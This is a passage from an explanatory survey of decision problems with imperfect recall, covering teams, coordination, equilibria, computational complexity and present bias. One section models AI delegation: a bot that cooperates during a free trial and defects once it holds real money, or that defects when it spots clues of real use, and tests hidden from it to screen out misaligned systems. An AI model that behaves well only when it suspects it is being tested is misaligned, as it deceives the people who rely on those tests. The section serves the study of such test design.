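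Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a chain of three controllers, in which the middle one must read its predecessor's signal and send a new one with the same action. With the first two controllers limited to linear rules, they found three solutions that no small change improves. In one, the first controller removes about 95% of the state. In another, both do almost nothing. These two have an objective value of 0.958, where lower is better. In the third, which has a value of 0.901, the first controller removes about half of the state and the second makes a further large correction. This third solution is the best of the three only if the variance of *x*₀ is between about 21.9 and 28.2. When the variance leaves that range, the best linear rules change abruptly, so a team that adjusts its rules gradually could miss the switch.

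### Passing on what the first member knew

Signalling is useful in Witsenhausen's problem because the second controller does not know what the first one saw. In 1972, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu identified a condition, called partially nested information, that removes the reason to signal. It holds if, whenever one member's action affects what another sees, the second member also knows everything the first knew when it acted. If information is partially nested, the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal, some linear rules are optimal.

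The second member knows the first member's information and rule, so it can work out what the first one did and subtract the effect of that action from its own observation. The remainder does not depend on anyone's action, so the team is effectively static again and Radner's theorem applies.

In Witsenhausen's problem, telling the second controller *x*₀ is enough to reduce the cost to 0, because the first controller can then do nothing and the second can subtract *x*₀ exactly.

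Perfect recall is stricter, because it requires each sub-agent to know what all the earlier ones knew, including those whose actions did not affect what it sees. The left-right problem fails both conditions, because its last sub-agent acts only if an earlier one goes on, but does not know what the earlier one saw.

### One coordinator for the whole team

Members who cannot share everything may still be able to use the information they have in common. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only this common information. The coordinator gives each member a prescription, which is a rule for turning the member's private information into an action. The members only apply their prescriptions, so the coordinator is the only decision maker. The coordinator does not have to exist, because every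 member has the common information and can work out the same prescriptions.

In their simplest example, two members each see one shared signal and one private signal, and every signal and action has two possible values. Each member can see four combinations of signals and so has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately. For each value, each member has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator needs to check only 32 pairs in total.

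The same idea works over many steps if the members add part of what they see and do to a shared memory at each step. The coordinator never forgets anything in that memory, so it has perfect recall. It does not see the state of the system or the members' private information, but it can track how likely each possibility is. Its task is then a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard problem for a single decision maker, which it can solve by working backward from the last step.

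A coordinator can change several sub-agents' rules at once, so it does not get stuck with both pressing B. But it can't supply information that the sub-agents lack. In the quadratic team, the sub-agents have no signal in common, so the coordinator would choose the rules they already use, and the team would earn 2, not 8/3.

The coordinator also has to choose functions instead of single actions. With ten possible private observations and two actions, each member has 1,024 possible prescriptions, and two members have more than a million pairs. In Witsenhausen's problem, the first prescription would have to specify an action for every possible value of *x*₀, so the coordinator faces the same difficult search for a staircase-shaped function.

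It therefore helps to reduce the private information first. Mahajan and Mannan describe two devices that send packets over a shared channel, where a transmission fails if both send at once. Each device knows its own current and past packet counts, and both know the transmission history. Packets arrive at the two devices independently. Whatever rule one device uses, the other loses nothing by ignoring its own past counts. This includes the best rule, so both devices can discard their past counts before the coordinator makes its choice. Considering one device at a time is safe here because it only narrows the search and does not pick the final rules.

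Carminati and colleagues use a related construction for teams that face an opponent, turning each team into a single player with perfect recall. They use a number *k* to measure how much the members' information differs. In their most compact version, the bound on the size of the problem is proportional to (*b* + 1)^(*k*+1), where *b* is the largest number of actions available at any point. When *b* is 2, the bound triples each time *k* rises by one.

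## Separate randomisation and opponents who respond

A team without absentmindedness gains nothing by acting at random when it faces only chance, but it may need to do so against an opponent, because a predictable team is easy to counter. In that case, sub-agents who each toss their own coin do worse than sub-agents who share one. Other people may also respond to what a decision maker will remember, and less memory can then leave everyone better off.

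### One draw or many

Kuhn's theorem states that with perfect recall, randomising step by step achieves whatever a single draw at the start achieves. To convert a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, set the probability of action *a* at information set *I* to

P(the drawn plan makes the choices leading to *I*, then *a*) / P(the drawn plan makes the choices leading to *I*).

If the single draw in the two-button problem with the lamp selects "A twice" or "B twice" with equal probability, the formula gives A a probability of one half at the first press. If the lamp is then over A, the drawn plan must have been "A twice", so the probability of A at the second press is 1. The presses always match, and the average payoff is 1.5, as with the single draw.

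When we multiply these fractions along a path, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the probability that the drawn plan makes every choice on the path. This works because perfect recall gives all the points in *I* the same record, so only one set of choices leads to *I*. Without the lamp, the second information set contains two records, so the formula fails.

The opposite conversion, from a behavioural strategy to a mixed one, does not need perfect recall. Carminati and colleagues note that it works as long as there is no absentmindedness, since the chooser can draw an action for every information set in advance. The absentminded driver's behavioural strategy has no mixed counterpart, because he needs a fresh draw at each exit.

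### Three-person matching pennies

Two team-mates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If all three pennies match, the team gains 1 and the opponent loses 1. Otherwise nobody gains or loses. Farina (2021) works through this game in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*.

Suppose the team-mates randomise separately and choose heads with probabilities *x* and *y*. The opponent knows these probabilities but not the outcomes. It loses *xy* on average if it chooses heads and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) if it chooses tails, so it chooses the side with the smaller loss. The product of the two losses is *x*(1 − *x*) × *y*(1 − *y*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller loss is at most 1/4. The team reaches this limit when each team-mate flips a fair coin, which gives the opponent an average payoff of −1/4.

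If the team-mates share one fair coin, they both choose heads or both choose tails. The opponent then matches them half the time whatever it does, so its expected payoff is −1/2. The team cannot do better, since the probabilities of two heads and two tails add up to at most 1.

Partial coordination also helps. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) measures coordination by how many bits of information one team-mate's action carries about the other's. Separate coins give 0 bits and a shared coin gives 1. If the team-mates match 89% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely, they share about half a bit, and the opponent already loses 0.445 on average.

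Separate randomisation also makes it matter which side fixes its probabilities first. If the opponent goes first, its best choice is a fair coin, and the team can reply with two heads and win half the time. That is twice what the team can guarantee when it goes first. In ordinary two-player zero-sum games the two values are equal, by John von Neumann's minmax theorem. Farina shows that the theorem fails for team-mates who randomise separately and holds again once they share a random draw.

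### Team-maxmin equilibrium and the price of uncorrelation

The two separate fair coins are an example of a team-maxmin equilibrium, which comes from von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. Each team member picks its own randomised strategy, and together these strategies maximise the payoff that the team can guarantee against an opponent who replies as well as possible:

max over *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁ of min over *r*ₙ of *U*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ).

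Here *r*ₙ is the opponent's strategy and *U* is the team's expected payoff. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) report in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that a team-maxmin equilibrium always exists, is unique except in degenerate cases, and is the best Nash equilibrium for the team.

The team may still end up in a worse equilibrium. Suppose both team-mates always choose heads and the opponent always chooses tails. The team gets 0, but neither team-mate can gain by switching to tails alone. They are stuck in the same way as the two sub-agents who both press B. Agreeing on probabilities beforehand raises the team's payoff to 1/4, and sharing a random draw raises it to 1/2.

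Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the team's payoff with a shared draw divided by its payoff with separate draws, after scaling all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. This ratio is 2 in matching pennies. They prove that it is at most *m*ⁿ⁻² in one-shot games with *n* players, including the opponent, and *m* actions per player.

The proof turns any shared strategy into separate strategies, one for each member. The first member plays each action as often as it did under the shared strategy. Every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions it used under the shared strategy. Any combination of actions that had probability *P* then has probability at least *P*/*m*ⁿ⁻², because the first member plays its part with probability at least *P* and each of the *n* − 2 others does so with probability at least 1/*m*. Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps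 at least 1/*m*ⁿ⁻² of its original expected payoff.

Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, extend the measure to games with several moves, in which team-mates may also learn things during play. They compare teams that cannot communicate, teams that can agree on a shared random draw beforehand, and teams that can also exchange information as they play. Each added ability gives the team at least as high a payoff against an opponent.

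Suppose ten team members each press one of two buttons, and the team receives a payoff of 1 only if all ten match the opponent's hidden choice. If each member chooses by flipping a separate coin, the team wins one game in 1,024 on average, whereas if they all follow one shared coin flip, it wins half the time, or 512 times as often.

But a shared coin cannot replace missing information. Celli and Gatti add a spy, a team member who sees the opponent's move but takes no action that directly affects the outcome. In one example, the opponent hides behind one of a hundred doors and the other team member must pick the same door. The team wins 1% of the time without messages, and every time if the spy can tell the other member which door to pick.

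In general, the worst-case loss grows without limit as the game gets larger. Celli and Gatti tested random games with three players and two actions per choice. In games with 2,048 endings, exchanging information during play can multiply the payoff by more than 45 in the worst case, but in their tests it less than doubled the payoff on average. The payoffs in these games were independent random numbers, so few of the games would have required team members' choices to match exactly. The averages are therefore a poor guide to tasks such as guarding a site, where an attacker may need only a gap between two patrols.

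### The forgetful penalty taker

A team of separate players always has an equilibrium, but the same team treated as a single forgetful player may have none. Wichardt (2008) showed this with a counterexample in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, which Tewolde and colleagues adapt into a penalty shoot-out. A shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. She scores only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. A goal gives her 3, anything else gives her −1, and the keeper's payoffs are the negatives of hers.

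| Shooter's two choices | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left, left** | −1 | 3 |
| **Left, right** | −1 | −1 |
| **Right, left** | −1 | −1 |
| **Right, right** | 3 | −1 |

If the keeper dives left more than half the time, the shooter's only best reply is to choose right twice, but then the keeper should always dive right. The same is true, with the sides reversed, if the keeper dives right more than half the time. If the keeper dives each way equally often, the shooter gets 1 by choosing the same side twice and less if she randomises at either step. She should therefore choose one side twice, but then the keeper should always dive that way. So no combination of behavioural strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

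This is matching pennies with one player in place of the two team-mates. If everyone uses fair coins, the shooter scores a quarter of the time and her expected payoff is 0. Neither of her sub-agents can improve on this alone, so it is an equilibrium of the agent form. But as a unified agent, she can change both choices at once and raise her expected payoff to 1.

Concavity, which Radner's theorem relies on for static teams, would also guarantee an equilibrium here. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) cites J. B. Rosen's result that a Nash equilibrium exists if each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. The shooter's payoff is not concave. Against an evenly divided keeper, "left twice" and "right twice" both yield 1, but the strategy halfway between them, a fair coin flip at each step, yields 0. Leon and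 colleagues prove that checking a game for concavity is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. They offer a series of increasingly powerful tests that eventually identifies almost every concave game as concave.

### Sharing a random seed

The shooter could toss one coin before the match and write the result on her glove. Her average payoff would then be 1 whatever the keeper did, but the note would be a form of memory.

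Team-mates can do something similar without talking during play. Farina describes them writing several joint plans in advance, putting each in an envelope, and drawing one envelope just before the game. If both can see the same clock, they can make the draw without meeting by using the time as the seed for a random number generator, which gives them both the same output.

This requires every sub-agent to have the seed when it acts and to use the same rule to turn it into a plan. The list of plans can be fairly short. Celli and Gatti prove that the team needs no more joint plans than the opponent has possible sequences of actions.

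The seed must also stay hidden from the opponent. In matching pennies, an opponent who can see the clock and knows the rule never matches the team, so the team gets 0, less than the 1/4 it could guarantee with separate coins. If the opponent learns the seed with probability *ε*, the team's average payoff is (1 − *ε*)/2, so sharing a seed does better than separate coins if *ε* is below one half.

In repeated games, team-mates can sometimes create a shared secret from their own past play. Bavly and Peretz study players who each start with a randomly chosen strategy and remember only a limited number of recent rounds. The team-mates' next moves can look coordinated to an opponent that has forgotten the earlier rounds, but they are independent to an opponent that remembers everything, which therefore loses only 1/4 per round in matching pennies. Bavly and Peretz prove that the average coordination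 per round is at most proportional to the team-mates' memory length divided by the opponent's, so an opponent with a much longer memory can almost eliminate this coordination.

### The bot with a free trial

Separation hurt the players in these examples because they needed to coordinate, but it can also help a player by making that player trustworthy. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that Alice can try for free before giving it her small savings, worth *ε*. She either leaves or starts the trial. The bot then cooperates or defects in the trial and, if it cooperates, faces the same choice once it has her money.

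| What happens | Bot's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice walks out** | 0 | *ε* |
| **Bot defects in the trial** | 0 | 2*ε* |
| **Bot cooperates both times** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bot cooperates, then defects** | 3 | 0 |

If the bot remembers the trial, it cooperates there and then takes the money for itself. Alice foresees this and leaves, so the bot gets 0 and she gets *ε*.

Now suppose the bot cannot tell the trial from real use. It must cooperate with the same probability *p* in both, so if Alice starts the trial, its expected payoff is

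2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*².

This rises until *p* = 1, so the bot always cooperates. Alice trusts it, and they receive 2 and 1. Giving the bot perfect recall would therefore hurt both. As with the forgetful shopkeeper, forgetting takes the place of a promise, but only if the other side knows about it. A bot that secretly regained its memory would earn 3.

The result also depends on how much defecting pays. If defecting in real use pays *T* instead of 3, the bot always cooperates only if *T* is at most 4. With *n* indistinguishable trials before the real use, its payoff is 2*p*ⁿ⁺¹ + *Tp*ⁿ(1 − *p*), and the limit rises to 2(*n* + 1). Nine trials are therefore enough to deter a bot that would be paid 20 for defecting.

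### Testing agents in simulation

The free trial works like a test that an agent has to pass before its owner uses it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) models a more direct test, in which one player can pay to simulate the other and see what it will do. Suppose there is no free trial, Alice's savings are worth 0.1, and a simulation costs her 0.01. If she always simulated, the bot would always cooperate, and she could avoid the cost by trusting it without simulating. So in equilibrium she simulates a third of the time and otherwise trusts the bot, which defects 10% of the time. The bot's expected payoff is 2 whether it cooperates or defects, and Alice's is 0.9 whether she simulates or not, so both do better than if she walked out.

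Here the simulation serves only to predict the bot's action. But an agent that cannot tell a simulation from the real world is absentminded, so it has to take into account that it may be in the simulation when it chooses.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, build a model on this uncertainty. Someone wants to delegate a task to an AI system that may have conflicting aims. They cannot restrict its options or punish it, but they can simulate the task and hide from the system whether it is being tested. Committing to a testing scheme lets them screen out a misaligned system during testing and also discipline its behaviour.

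Both effects appear in the free-trial game if defecting in real use pays 6. With full memory, the bot would pass the trial every time and then always defect. If it cannot tell the trial from real use, its best *p* is 3/4. It then fails the trial a quarter of the time and defects in real use in only 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%, of cases.

Commitment matters because a tester may be tempted to skip tests that the agent is likely to pass. In the simulation example, Alice gets 0.9 in expectation without commitment. If she could commit to simulating every time, the bot would always cooperate and she would get 0.99.

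The trial must also look like real use. Suppose the original bot can recognise 30% of real uses by a clue that is absent from the trial. It defects when it sees the clue and cooperates otherwise, including in the trial, so Alice's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.7. If it can recognise every real use, Alice is in the same position as with a bot that has full memory, so she walks out.

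## How much is lost, and how hard the best plan is to find

The free-trial bot gained from forgetting because Alice responded to it. A decision maker who faces only chance and plays optimally cannot gain by forgetting and may lose. Berker and colleagues measure the loss by the value of recall, which in this setting is the best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by the best expected payoff without it. It was 1.2 in the left-right problem. The absentminded driver would get home every time if he remembered passing the first exit, so his value of recall is 4 / (4/3) = 3.

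Perfect recall here restores only what the decision maker once knew or did, and does not reveal chance events it never saw. This distinction depends on how the tree is drawn. Berker and colleagues show that one can always turn missing information into forgotten information by adding a step where the decision maker sees the missing fact but has only one available action. The added step doesn't change the best plan, but it can raise the value of recall. Because the value of recall is a ratio, it also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to all the driver's payoffs changes none of his choices, but lowers his value of recall from 3 to 14 / 11.33, or about 1.24.

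### Absentmindedness and chance

For a single decision maker who plays optimally, only absentmindedness and chance can raise the value of recall above 1. Without either, the decision maker can pick the ending with the highest payoff and plan the actions that lead there. The path meets each information set at most once, so the plan never requires two different actions at the same information set, and no chance event can divert the decision maker. This is why forgetting the first press does not lower the best achievable payoff in the two-button problem.

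Absentmindedness alone can make the loss enormous. Suppose someone has to choose L or R in *n* identical steps, where *n* is even, and receives 1 only for choosing L in the first half and R in the second. Any mistake ends the task with 0. With memory this is trivial. Without it, the same probability *p* of choosing L applies at every step, so the expected payoff is

*p*^(*n*/2) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*/2).

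The payoff is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 2⁻ⁿ. That is 1/1,024 for ten steps and less than one millionth for twenty.

The loss depends on how varied the required actions are. If the task were to choose L nine times and then R once, the best plan would choose L with probability 0.9 and succeed about 3.9% of the time. Berker and colleagues measure this with an absentmindedness coefficient *α*(*z*) for each ending *z*. For every information set that the path to *z* passes through more than once, they calculate the share of visits that require each action. They then multiply together the shares for the actions required at each of these visits. If there are no chance events, a decision maker who uses the shares as its probabilities reaches *z* with probability *α*(*z*). The value of recall is at most 1/*α* for the ending with the highest payoff. For the driver, getting home requires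 continuing once and exiting once, so *α* is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the bound is 4, while the actual value is 3.

Chance can cause a loss even without absentmindedness. Suppose chance draws one of *n* equally likely symbols. The decision maker sees the symbol and has to name it twice, but has forgotten it by the second time. It receives 1 if both answers are right. It would always succeed if it remembered the symbol. Because it forgets, it can get the first answer right every time but has to guess the second, so its best expected payoff is 1/*n*.

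The bound on this kind of loss uses a branching factor *β*, which limits how many endings chance can produce under a plan without randomness. If the best plan with full memory leads to at most *β* endings, one of them must contribute at least 1/*β* of the expected payoff. A forgetful decision maker can aim for that ending alone, so it loses at most a factor of *β*.

The two bounds multiply when a problem has both features:

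value of recall ≤ (largest *β* at any chance event) / (smallest *α* of any ending).

This bound holds for all non-negative payoffs on the same tree, so it often greatly overstates the loss in a particular problem. For some kinds of payoff, the loss stays small however large the problem gets. For example, Berker and colleagues apply a result by Albert Jiang and others to guards who protect equally valuable targets but cannot coordinate their random patrols. Coordination would improve the guards' payoff by a factor of at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58.

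### How bad an equilibrium can be

These bounds assume that the decision maker finds the best plan its memory allows. Sub-agents may instead settle on a worse equilibrium, which adds a second loss. A similar loss occurs among selfish players, such as drivers who each choose the fastest route and together cause congestion. Economists and computer scientists measure it with the price of anarchy, which compares the total payoff in the worst equilibrium with the best possible total.

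Tim Roughgarden developed a general way to bound the price of anarchy, called smoothness, which Berker and colleagues adapt to a single decision maker. A problem is (*λ*, *μ*)-smooth if there is some reference plan *π*\* such that, for every plan *π*,

average payoff from switching one information set to *π*\* ≥ *λU*\* − *μU*(*π*),

where *U*\* is the optimal payoff and the average runs over all the information sets. In an EDT equilibrium, no such switch raises the payoff, so *U*(*π*) is at least as large as the left-hand side. Rearranging gives

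*U*(*π*) ≥ *λ*/(1 + *μ*) × *U*\*.

In the two-button problem, we can use pressing A with probability 1/3 each time as the reference plan. If either sub-agent does this, the expected payoff is 2/3 whatever the other does. Since the optimum is 2, the problem is (1/3, 0)-smooth, and every equilibrium is worth at least a third of the optimum. The randomised equilibrium is worth exactly a third. If pressing A twice paid 100 instead of 2, the same method would guarantee only 1/101 of the optimum.

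The guarantee is much better when sub-agents' contributions overlap instead of having to match. Suppose each sub-agent places a sensor, and the payoff is the number of rooms that at least one sensor covers. Berker and colleagues show that a broad class of such problems, in which each addition is worth less the more is already covered, satisfies a slightly extended definition with *λ* = *μ* = 1. Every equilibrium is therefore worth at least half the optimum, and some are worth exactly half. For example, suppose the first sensor can cover room 1 or room 2, and the second can cover room 1 or an empty wall. If the first covers room 1 and the second covers the wall, neither sub-agent can improve the payoff alone, although together they could cover both rooms.

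The total loss relative to an optimal decision maker with full memory is at most (1 + *μ*)/*λ* times the memory bound.

### The expected payoff as a polynomial

Computing the best plan is a separate difficulty. The probability of each ending is the product of the probabilities of the choices and chance events leading to it. The expected payoff is the sum of each ending's payoff times its probability, so it is a polynomial in the choice probabilities. Examples are the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*² and the two-button problem's 2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

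Absentmindedness produces powers such as *p*². Without it, each product contains at most one probability from each information set, so the payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one set while the others stay fixed. A linear function is highest at an extreme, where one action is certain. The decision maker can therefore replace each random choice in turn with a definite action without lowering the payoff, so some optimal plan needs no randomness.

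The translation also works in reverse. The polynomial 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*, for example, becomes a decision problem in which chance first picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the decision maker passes through information set *x* twice and *y* once, and receives 4 if it always goes left. If it picks the second, the decision maker passes through *x*, *y* and *z* once each, and receives −6 if it always goes left. All other endings yield 0. Each term comes up half the time, so the expected payoff is the original polynomial. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials over probabilities.

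### Why the best plan is hard to find

With perfect recall or A-loss recall, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With imperfect recall in general, finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

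*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* uses logic puzzles to give a short proof that the best plan is hard to find. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy them all. In the corresponding decision problem, chance picks a condition and asks the decision maker for the values of its three variables. The decision maker receives 1 if its answers satisfy the condition. When asked about *x*, it does not know which condition chance picked, so it must give the same answer in every case. It can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding the best plan would also solve the puzzle.

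This construction involves no absentmindedness. The task would be easy if the decision maker could see and remember which condition chance had picked, because it could then tailor its answers to that condition.

An approximate answer can be just as hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues note that for any fixed gap below 1/8, it is NP-complete to tell whether some plan reaches a target payoff or every plan falls short of it by at least that gap. Finding an EDT equilibrium is no easier in general, because when a problem has only one information set, its EDT equilibria are exactly its optimal plans.

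### Where gradient methods stop

CDT equilibria are easier to find because they only require that no small change that keeps the probabilities valid raises the expected payoff to first order. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that they are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of the expected payoff, as such points are called in optimisation. A gradient method, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of steepest improvement, stops at these points.

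Finding one to high precision can still be hard. The relevant complexity class is CLS, short for continuous local search, which covers problems that one can solve by following a smooth function until small steps no longer help. It is the overlap of two older classes:

- **PLS** covers searches for a solution that no neighbouring solution beats, such as a delivery route that no swap of two stops would shorten.
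- **PPAD** covers problems in which the searcher knows one end of a path through an enormous network and has to find another end. Computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is one of them.

A CLS-complete problem belongs to CLS and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Finding an approximate CDT equilibrium is CLS-complete if the permitted error can be exponentially small and there is a known lower limit on how often a plan visits any information set that it reaches at all. Without that limit, the problem is still at least as hard as every problem in CLS, but the proof that it belongs to CLS no longer works.

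| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| **Best plan with perfect or A-loss recall** | Polynomial time |
| **Best plan with imperfect recall** | NP-hard |
| **CDT equilibrium, exponentially small error** | CLS-complete under the condition above |
| **CDT equilibrium, moderate error** | Polynomial in 1/error, by gradient descent |

The last two rows are compatible because the number of gradient steps grows with 1/error. If it grows with the square of 1/error, for example, each additional decimal place takes a hundred times as many steps, so three decimal places may be easy to compute while a hundred are infeasible.

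### Training a shared policy

Suppose a developer trains a policy shared by several copies of a program, using gradient steps on their joint payoff. The slope for an action equals its CDT value, which weights each point in the information set by the probability of reaching it. Training therefore pushes the policy towards a CDT equilibrium, which may be much worse than the best shared policy. Once the policy is there, even unlimited training time and exact gradients do not improve it. Situations that the copies rarely meet also produce small slopes, and those they never meet produce none, so training does not correct bad behaviour there.

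How often this matters depends on the problem and the starting point. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of cases in which almost every starting point is bad. One member has the payoff (*x*⁵⁰ − 0.1)²/0.1, where *x* is a probability. The optimum is 8.1, at *x* = 1. The payoff falls as *x* rises from 0 to about 0.955, so a gradient method that starts at random has a 95% chance of ending at *x* = 0, where the payoff is 0.1.

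The comparison with training language models is only an analogy. Instances of one model in separate contexts share a policy, but the theorem assumes that the probabilities at each information set can change independently. In a language model, the same weights determine the choices in all contexts, so improving one choice can change many others. Developers also estimate gradients from samples and often stop training before it converges. Language models usually compute probabilities in a way that makes the gradient nearly zero when an action is very unlikely, so training can stall at a policy that is not even a CDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues study only problems small enough to write out as complete trees, and leave larger ones to future work.

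### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark contains 61 such problems, whose trees have between 86 and about 23 million points. Some model an agent that has to pass simulated tests before its owner uses it. Others resemble the game Battleship, except that the player forgets every miss, just as a medical system might have to delete the records of unsuitable patients. The rest are random trees.

The first method tested was Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global optimum and proves it has found it. Gurobi finished on only 17 of the 61 problems. It finished on no simulated test with more than about 100,000 points, and on no other problem with more than about 20,000. The next methods tested look only for CDT equilibria. Projected gradient descent takes a step along the slope and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. AMSGrad also adapts its steps to earlier slopes.

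Regret matching instead keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called regret matching+ resets negative totals to zero. If the absentminded driver uses this variant and starts by continuing with probability 0.5, the slope of his expected payoff is 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting, so the mixture averages 2.5. Only continuing has a positive total, so he next continues with probability 1. Exiting then has the higher slope, and his next two probabilities of continuing are 0.2 and 0.66, the second of which is close to the optimal 2/3.

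| Method | Converged | Matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| **Gurobi** | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| **Projected gradient descent** | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| **AMSGrad** | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| **Regret matching** | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| **Regret matching+** | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching+ had the best average rank for speed, although it has no settings to tune. The experiments used the best of four step sizes for gradient descent on each problem, and the best of 27 combinations of settings for AMSGrad. On the largest random tree, regret matching+ took 23 minutes and gradient descent took more than three and a half hours. On most of the problems that both methods finished, the advantage of regret matching+ was a factor of ten or less, although the paper describes it as often several orders of magnitude. The stronger evidence for regret matching+ is that it solved many problems that gradient descent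 failed to finish.

None of these methods guarantees a good plan. On one random tree with about 12,000 points, Gurobi took more than an hour to establish that the optimum was 1.00, while regret matching+ stopped at 0.93 in under a second. Regret matching+ can also fail badly because its first steps are large. When the task is to choose L twice and then R twice without memory, it jumps to always choosing L or always choosing R unless it starts at exactly one half. Both plans yield 0, and it stays there because the slope is zero. Gradient descent finds the optimum if it starts close enough to it.

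### Proving that a plan is the best

A plan's payoff does not show whether a better plan exists. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use a method that can prove that none does. The idea is to show that the gap between a target payoff and the expected payoff is a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For the driver,

4/3 − (4*p* − 3*p*²) = 3(*p* − 2/3)².

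The right-hand side is never negative, so no plan yields more than 4/3. It equals zero only at *p* = 2/3.

Larger problems need more complicated expressions, which may also use the fact that probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. A computer searches for the lowest target that has such a proof, allowing more complex expressions at each level. Zheng and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds converge to the optimum. Without absentmindedness, a version that considers only definite actions gives the exact optimum by level *ℓ* + 1, where *ℓ* is the number of information sets. This is consistent with NP-hardness because the computation grows very quickly with the level.

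In tests on random problems with three actions at each information set, the method certified the optimum in every reported case. Projected gradient descent reached the optimum from 71–88% of its random starting points, depending on problem size, but from only about 1% on some individual problems. Even then, a hundred restarts would usually find the optimum, but they would not prove it was optimal.

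That proof takes much longer as the number of information sets grows. For polynomials of degree 6, the average running time rose from 0.086 seconds with two information sets to 1,695 seconds with six. Some problems in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues have hundreds of information sets, far more than this method can currently handle.

### Adding only some memory

If the best plan is too hard to find, a designer could make the problem easier by giving the decision maker more memory. Even partial memory never hurts an optimal decision maker, but it can hurt sub-agents, because splitting an information set also splits control over it.

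In the example of two identical copies with two buttons, the EDT test ruled out pressing B twice only because both presses belonged to one information set. A decision maker that remembers whether it has already pressed a button, but not which one, has two separate information sets, so the bad equilibrium of pressing B twice returns. The stricter EDT-Nash test would rule it out if the decision maker also remembered which button it had pressed, but does not rule it out with only the partial memory.

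Choosing which memories to add is also NP-hard. Berker and colleagues limit how many times a designer may split information sets, because many algorithms slow down as the number of sets grows. In their proof, chance draws an item, which the decision maker sees and then forgets. The decision maker must then name a group from a list of three-item groups, and receives 1 if the group contains the item. With six items and one split, the designer can divide the items into two halves and let the decision maker remember which half contains the drawn item. This guarantees a payoff of 1 only if both halves are groups on the list.

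With 30 items and nine splits, the designer has to divide the items into ten non-overlapping groups of three, all taken from a given list. There are more than 10¹⁸ ways to divide the items into threes, and deciding whether a list allows such a division is a standard NP-hard problem. The choice remains NP-hard even if the designer can instantly look up the best payoff for any memory arrangement.

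## Sub-agents with aims of their own

In the problems so far, all of a decision maker's sub-agents have received the same payoff. They could get stuck on a bad plan, but they always agreed on which ending was best, and without absentmindedness the optimal plan was always an equilibrium. That guarantee no longer holds once sub-agents have different payoffs, because the best plan for one may give another a reason to deviate.

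### Selves that discount differently

For Strotz's saver, the weight of a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, so it changes as the date approaches. A simple version of this present bias gives a weight of 1 to whatever happens today and 0.5 to everything later. Suppose a task costs 4 tomorrow and brings a benefit of 6 the day after. Its value is

judged today: 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = +1,

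judged tomorrow: −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1.

He plans today to do the task but abandons the plan tomorrow. If he discounted at a constant rate, each day's delay would multiply a payoff by the same factor *k*. The task's value would then be *k*(−4 + 6*k*) when judged today and −4 + 6*k* when judged tomorrow. These always have the same sign, so the two selves would agree.

Strotz calls people who don't foresee such reversals "spendthrifts", and economists now call them naive. People who do foresee them can either bind themselves in advance or consider only plans that they will follow. Economists now call those who do the latter sophisticated. In this example, neither the naive nor the sophisticated chooser does the task, but only the naive one expects to. A chooser who binds himself in advance does it, and a fine of slightly more than 1, payable tomorrow for skipping the task, is enough to bind him.

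The three choosers differ more if the task is compulsory and gets harder with delay. Say it takes 4 units of effort today, 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after, which is the last day. The naive chooser compares 4 with half of 6 and postpones the task. Tomorrow he compares 6 with half of 10 and postpones it again. The sophisticated chooser works backward and sees that tomorrow's self would postpone, so he compares 4 with half of 10 and does the task today. The committed chooser binds himself to do it tomorrow.

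| Chooser | Does the task | Actual cost | Cost as judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | On the last day | 10 | 5 |
| **Sophisticated** | Today | 4 | 4 |
| **Committed** | Tomorrow | 6 | 3 |

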